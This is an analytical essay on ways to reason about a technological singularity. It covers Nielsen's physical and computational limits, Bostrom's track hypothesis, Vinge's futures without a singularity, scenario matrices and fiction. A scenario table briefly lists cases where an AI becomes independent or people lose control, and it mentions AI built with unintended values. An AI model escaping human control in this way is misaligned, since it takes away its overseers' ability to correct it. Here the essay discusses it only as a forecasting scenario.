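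When Mars is closest to the Earth, a radio signal takes about six minutes to get there and back. To a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, six minutes feels like more than 11 years. So a civilisation of such minds couldn't think as a single mind across both planets, except about questions that could wait years for an answer. It would need decision-makers on each planet, and they might disagree.

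Nielsen's most interesting example is quantum cloning, because it shows how long a limit can go unnoticed. Suppose a device can copy two quantum states, a and b, so that a becomes aa and b becomes bb. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the device does to a combination of the two is the sum of what it does to each:

a + b → aa + bb

But two true copies of the combination would be

(a + b)(a + b) = aa + ab + ba + bb

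No device can copy every unknown quantum state. Physicists had known the necessary facts since the 1920s, but two groups published the result only in 1982. It could matter to the singularity scenarios if a person's memories depended on delicate quantum states in the brain, which most neuroscientists doubt. In that case nobody, however intelligent, could make a million copies of that person by copying those states.

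Computer science also sets limits. Nielsen mentions Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A description a few hundred bits long can specify a circuit with more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer scientists have proved that no program for an ordinary computer can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen overstates the result by saying it has been proved for quantum computers too, though most experts would expect it to be true.

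Vinge conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that nobody could achieve. This contradicts a traveller's guess in *Marooned in Realtime* that people had become able to achieve any goal they could state objectively.

The method's main weakness is that it rules out few possibilities on the questions people care about. Nielsen doubted that anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop, since forecasters can hardly do this for our own society. We can infer from relativity that a government of fast minds would have trouble ruling Mars directly, but we can't infer whether that government would be cruel.

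### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom thought that the values of whoever builds the first superintelligence might tell us more. His argument has four steps:

1. People will create the superintelligence, so it will have its creators' values unless they make a serious mistake.
2. It will keep its most basic values. High intelligence doesn't by itself make a mind rebel and choose a worthier goal.
3. Its technology will let it rearrange the world to suit those values.
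4. The world will therefore tend towards a state that contains as much as possible of whatever it values.

Bostrom called the course of events leading to each such state a "track". A forecaster would only need to list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. That list would still leave a lot unknown. Even if we knew that a superintelligence aimed to maximize pleasure in the universe, we might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve this, or imagine how it would feel to live in that universe.

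Yudkowsky's comment in the same debate contradicts the hypothesis almost completely. He wanted to build an AI without fixed goals and expected it to work out what was truly good by reasoning. If that were possible, the builders' values would hardly matter, because every sufficiently intelligent machine would reach the same conclusions about what is good. He later abandoned this view, and most of his warnings about AI now depend on a view much closer to Bostrom's second step.

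The first step is the most doubtful. If builders can't reliably give a machine the values they intend, there may be an enormous number of tracks, not a handful. Bostrom found it hard to take seriously a superintelligence with a pointless goal, such as turning the universe into park benches, because nobody would choose to build one. But someone could build one by mistake, and his 2014 book treats such mistakes as a central danger. The hypothesis also assumes that people's values are clear enough to maximise. Many people want their children to be happy, free and honest, but have never decided how much of one they would give up for another.

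Some predictions hold even if we don't know which path a singularity would take. Minds that want pleasure, mathematical proofs or park benches would all find matter and energy useful. This supports Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. The main exceptions would be minds that valued leaving the universe alone.

We can also test this prediction against the lack of any sign of alien colonists. At half the speed of light, colonists would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years, and the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. If many civilisations had produced superintelligences of this kind, some should have arrived long ago. Vinge had suggested that advanced civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this, and in his reply Vinge thought that self-destruction better explained their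 absence. It could also be that hardly any civilisations have existed.

### Futures without a singularity

Other writers have tried to cover the possibilities by describing several futures. David Brin, a novelist who took part in Hanson's debate, offered three: some form of singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat to a more traditional society that discourages dangerous research. Broderick's 2000 paper "Tearing Toward the Spike" lists a larger set of branching futures. In some of them his Spike never happens, either because of a disaster or because progress continues steadily.

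Vinge did more of this than might be expected of the singularity's best-known advocate. In his replies of 1998, he suggested pretending that it is 2050, that nothing dramatic has happened, and that you have to write an essay on why this was obvious all along. His own essay would have blamed software. He proposed, half seriously, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware:

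E = c · log H

Here E is the effectiveness of the software, H is the power of the hardware and c is a constant. If hardware doubles every two years, log H rises by the same amount every two years, so exponential progress in hardware gives only linear progress in software. After 40 years the hardware is about a million times more powerful, but the software's gain is only twice what it was after 20 years.

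Vinge admitted that the law had no definite meaning until someone specified how to measure the effectiveness of software. The choice of measure could decide whether progress looks slow, as with chess programs and the Elo scale. He still took the possibility seriously, and when he ranked his scenarios in September 1998, he put the failure to manage complex software second, behind only a very sudden singularity arising from networks of small computers.

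In a talk to computer specialists, Vinge (2005) advised them not to accept any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any "single grand projection". He based three of his four scenarios on what can happen to exponential growth in hardware:

- Growth ends in collapse. Computer chips are now in nearly everything, so an attack or a flaw that disabled most of them at once could stop civilisation. Vinge suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since their skills might help people recover.
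- Growth levels off. Software projects get larger and fail more often, and programmers spend their time either digging through old code or rewriting it.
- Growth continues for long enough to produce a singularity. He thought this the most likely of the futures that were not disasters.
- Growth continues for at least a few more years, and governments use the tiny computers in everyday objects to enforce the law everywhere. Vinge couldn't name a clear example in fiction, though he was using the idea in his next novel.

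He added that this method doesn't cover every possible surprise. But it produces advice that a forecast of one future would miss. For example, someone who expected only a singularity would have no reason to support hobbyists with vacuum tubes.

Vinge returned to the subject in 2007 and imagined futures without a singularity. The Long Now Foundation (2007), which promotes long-term thinking and hosted his talk, said he had to do this because a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), software keeps failing to make good use of better hardware, and people enter an "Age of Failed Dreams". He then described three possibilities. Nuclear powers might threaten each other with destruction again, especially if environmental problems made them desperate. Civilisation might collapse and recover repeatedly. Or there might be a golden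 age, which Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar travel, describes as a worldwide spread of tolerance and better education.

Centauri Dreams also reports that he mainly recommended developing cheaper ways into space and building settlements that could survive without the Earth. The stars are less remote if people have thousands of years, since the nearest is a little over 400 years away at 1 per cent of the speed of light. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2030 would probably expect machines to do this work.

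### A scenario matrix

Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist, suggested a more systematic method in 1998. He proposed collecting all the scenarios one can find, including those with no singularity, and identifying the assumptions they differ on. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a matrix. Every published scenario has a cell, and an empty cell represents a scenario that nobody has developed. Vinge liked the idea and said that, for a science-fiction writer, almost every cell would have stories in it.

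A small version can use three questions: which technology comes first, how fast it spreads, and who controls it. Three technologies, two speeds and three kinds of control give 18 cells. In the table below, "fast" means that the technology transforms the world within two years.

| | One group controls it | Many groups control it | People lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, fast | Builders of a safe AI use it to stop all rivals (Yudkowsky's example) | Empty | An AI becomes independent in about a week (Yudkowsky, 2008) |
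| AI, slow | Empty | More's surge | *AI 2027*, the ending with a race against China |
| Brain emulation, fast | Empty | *The Age of Em* | Ems seize people's property |
| Brain emulation, slow | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Nanotechnology, fast | Early users dominate everyone else | *Singularity Sky* | Gray goo |
| Nanotechnology, slow | *The Diamond Age* | Nanotechnology spreads much as computers did | Empty |

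Sandberg discussed two of the nanotechnology cells in Hanson's debate. He doubted that the first users could dominate everyone else, because competitors would have their own prototypes and being able to make powerful devices doesn't mean being able to use them well. He expected nanotechnology to develop quickly and to reach most people, as computers and mobile phones did.

The most obvious gap in the earlier debate is a scenario in which brain emulation spreads slowly. For that to happen, emulations ("ems") would have to be expensive to run. An expensive scan wouldn't be enough, because one scan can supply any number of copies. Suppose that running one em at human speed costs $1 million a year at first, and that the cost halves every two years. It would take nearly nine years to fall to $50,000, about the pay of an ordinary worker. Until then, employers would copy only people whose work is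 worth far more than that, and most human wages would be safe.

Those nine years would be very different from Hanson's scenario. There might be only a few thousand ems, many of them famous, and courts would have time to decide whether an em can resign or own property before there were billions of them. If one government owned the only good scans, it could decide whose mind to copy. This is not a prediction, but it shows why the cost of running an em is worth tracking.

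Nanotechnology could also escape human control and spread slowly, whereas the usual replicator scenario is over in days or months. A kilogram of replicators that doubled once a year in the soil would weigh about 1,000 tonnes after 20 years, which people might easily overlook, and about a billion tonnes after 40. Freitas's detection method would work badly because the replicators would give off little heat. The danger would be more like an invasive weed than gray goo, and the best protection might be ordinary soil surveys.

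Some cells may be empty for a good reason. For example, many groups seem unlikely to control an AI that transforms the world within two years, unless several companies succeed at almost the same time or somebody publishes the program. We can still use an empty cell to ask which of these events would have to happen.

The matrix also has faults that more cells won't fix. Ten questions with two answers each would give 1,024 cells, far more than anyone could think through. The cells aren't equally likely, so we can't estimate probabilities by counting them. Using fewer questions risks oversimplifying, and Roth (2024) complains that even sophisticated scenario designs often reduce the future to two key factors and four squares.

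A more serious problem is that the questions come from existing scenarios and so miss the same possibilities. The table has no place for Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, since it assumes that some technology arrives. It also assumes that somebody must be in control. Nielsen pointed out that humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that people don't use. Vinge suggested that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster.

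### When the singularity became the default

By 2009, some people who took the singularity seriously thought that it was getting too much attention. *Singularity and Surge Scenarios*, a blog post that builds on More's idea of a surge, argues that the success of Kurzweil's version had left people discussing only whether they were for or against it. *Singularity and Surge Scenarios* (2009) calls for "a more diverse portfolio of futures" and offers ten. There are five rates of change, and at most of them the change can come about either voluntarily or by central direction:

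| Rate of change | Voluntary or unplanned | Centrally directed |
|---|---|---|
| Technology goes backwards | U-Turn | Hard Return |
| Technology stands still | Steady State | Full Stop |
| Slow, steady progress | Strolling | Marching |
| Exponential progress with setbacks | Emergent Surge | Forced Surge |

The fifth rate is the singularity itself. The post's label for it, "Humanity-Positive Singularity", indicates whether people benefit but not whether anyone planned it, so the matrix seems to switch criteria at the rate readers would most like explained. The post's historical evidence is also weak in places. It cites western Europe from about 500 to 1000 AD as close to Full Stop, but watermills and heavy ploughs spread during those centuries.

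The post is more useful on the difference between a surge and a singularity. It lists things that could limit progress to a surge, including slow adoption, organisational inertia, money already spent on older equipment, and regulation, with American nuclear power as an example. These are much easier to study than superintelligence. For instance, an economist could measure how long hospitals take to adopt a new scanner and whether better software has shortened that time.

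The novelist Karl Schroeder makes a broader complaint in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (Schroeder, 2011). He argues that the singularity, once a shocking alternative to the usual view of the future, has become the usual view, with its own institutions and champions. He calls the future everybody assumes will happen a default future. His example of planning for one is the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border before the Second World War, which the German army mostly went around.

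This was at least partly true of science fiction. The Los Angeles Review of Books cites a 2011 talk that named the singularity as one of the genre's three current obsessions, along with steampunk and slipstream. In 2005, Vinge estimated that about half of modern interstellar adventures had posthumans in the background. He thought many writers felt they had to mention the singularity, if only to explain why it stayed mostly offstage.

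Schroeder thought the singularity had become a whole set of assumptions, so he offered a rival set, which he called the Rewilding, rather than another scenario that he didn't think would help. Unlike the singularity, in which intelligence transforms the world, the Rewilding assumes that values drive change and that no amount of intelligence can be the main cause. Those values come from the kind of body a creature has. In the Rewilding, the most efficient technology becomes more and more like nature, until people no longer have to direct it.

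Schroeder said that all of this could be wrong and that it wasn't his job to find out. That is acceptable for a thought experiment, but a planner would want to know how to tell a world heading for the Rewilding from one heading for a singularity. One possible sign of the Rewilding is that machines would keep getting better at solving problems, while people's lives would change only when they wanted different things. A singularity should eventually change people's lives whatever they want. The Rewilding has one advantage over the matrix above, because it challenges an assumption that every cell shares.

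### Showing a singularity from outside

Novelists can't describe the thoughts of a mind they can't understand, but they can show what it does to other people. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes several ways to handle this. A story can stop just before the change, or follow animals and people whom it affects less. In Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), for example, almost everyone becomes far more intelligent, and a man with a learning disability is one of the main characters.

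Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* skips the period in which humanity disappears, so Vinge never has to say what it would be like to be superhuman. Its travellers spend that period inside stasis fields, which stop time for whoever is in them, and afterwards have to work out why everyone else has gone. Some suspect that humanity moved on to something greater, while others suspect that something killed everyone. An empty planet fits both theories, so the travellers and readers need other evidence to tell which is right.

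Stross takes the opposite approach in *Accelerando* (2005) and stays close to the change as it happens, following three generations of one family while other minds take the solar system apart and turn it into a Matrioshka brain, a set of nested shells of computers powered by the sun. His main characters can copy themselves and come back from the dead, but they still want recognisable things and quarrel with their relatives. The new minds trade with one another under a system called Economics 2.0, which nobody can take part in while remaining human. The novel explains very little about how this system works, but it makes a definite claim about the future that economists could discuss, which is that people can lose their place in an economy without anyone attacking them.

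In an essay for a 1996 British science-fiction convention, which he attached to his replies to Hanson's commenters, Vinge also tried to describe the other side of the singularity directly. He looked for existing things that compete without a fixed self. Bacteria pass genes to one another, so a losing strain may still contribute to later solutions. Companies merge and split, and the knowledge of a bankrupt firm can survive in its former employees. He imagined a network of billions of minds in which losing a competition need not mean death. The minds would join together for a hard problem and then separate into smaller ones, some perhaps no larger than a human mind.

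The comparisons with bacteria and companies make the idea much easier to examine. Bacteria also poison each other in huge numbers, and a company's knowledge survives bankruptcy because its employees are still alive. A merged mind might not preserve its parts. Vinge's hopeful conclusion therefore depends on whether the winners have a reason to keep the losers, a question that also applies to any other posthuman society.

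### What makes speculation more than invention

At the end of the 1998 debate, Porter claimed to have discovered what would really happen by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He said the results confirmed, for example, that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and that change would keep accelerating forever.

Porter's answers weren't especially silly, since serious writers have defended many of the same claims. They were arbitrary because a different coin flip on one question would have left the other answers unchanged. In *The Age of Em*, by contrast, cheap copying leads to low wages, so anyone who assumes that copying is expensive has to change the wages too. This lets a reader disagree with a particular step in the reasoning.

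Good speculation should also tell people what to look for. Vinge noted in 1998 that painful software failures would happen whether or not a singularity was coming, so they were a poor guide. He suggested watching how engineers built their most powerful systems. If they kept specifying everything in advance, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, a singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years the best systems might be easiest to describe as animals. His other signs were lasting unemployment caused by technology, and leading research groups that no longer ran short of skilled people.

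The sign about engineering has largely appeared. Developers now train neural networks on examples and then experiment to find out what the networks can do. This counts against the no-singularity future that Vinge feared most, in which people never get beyond conventional software engineering. It is weaker evidence for a singularity, since trained systems could also level off. Vinge could be partly right about this in 2026 because he wrote down in 1998 what he expected to see in each case.
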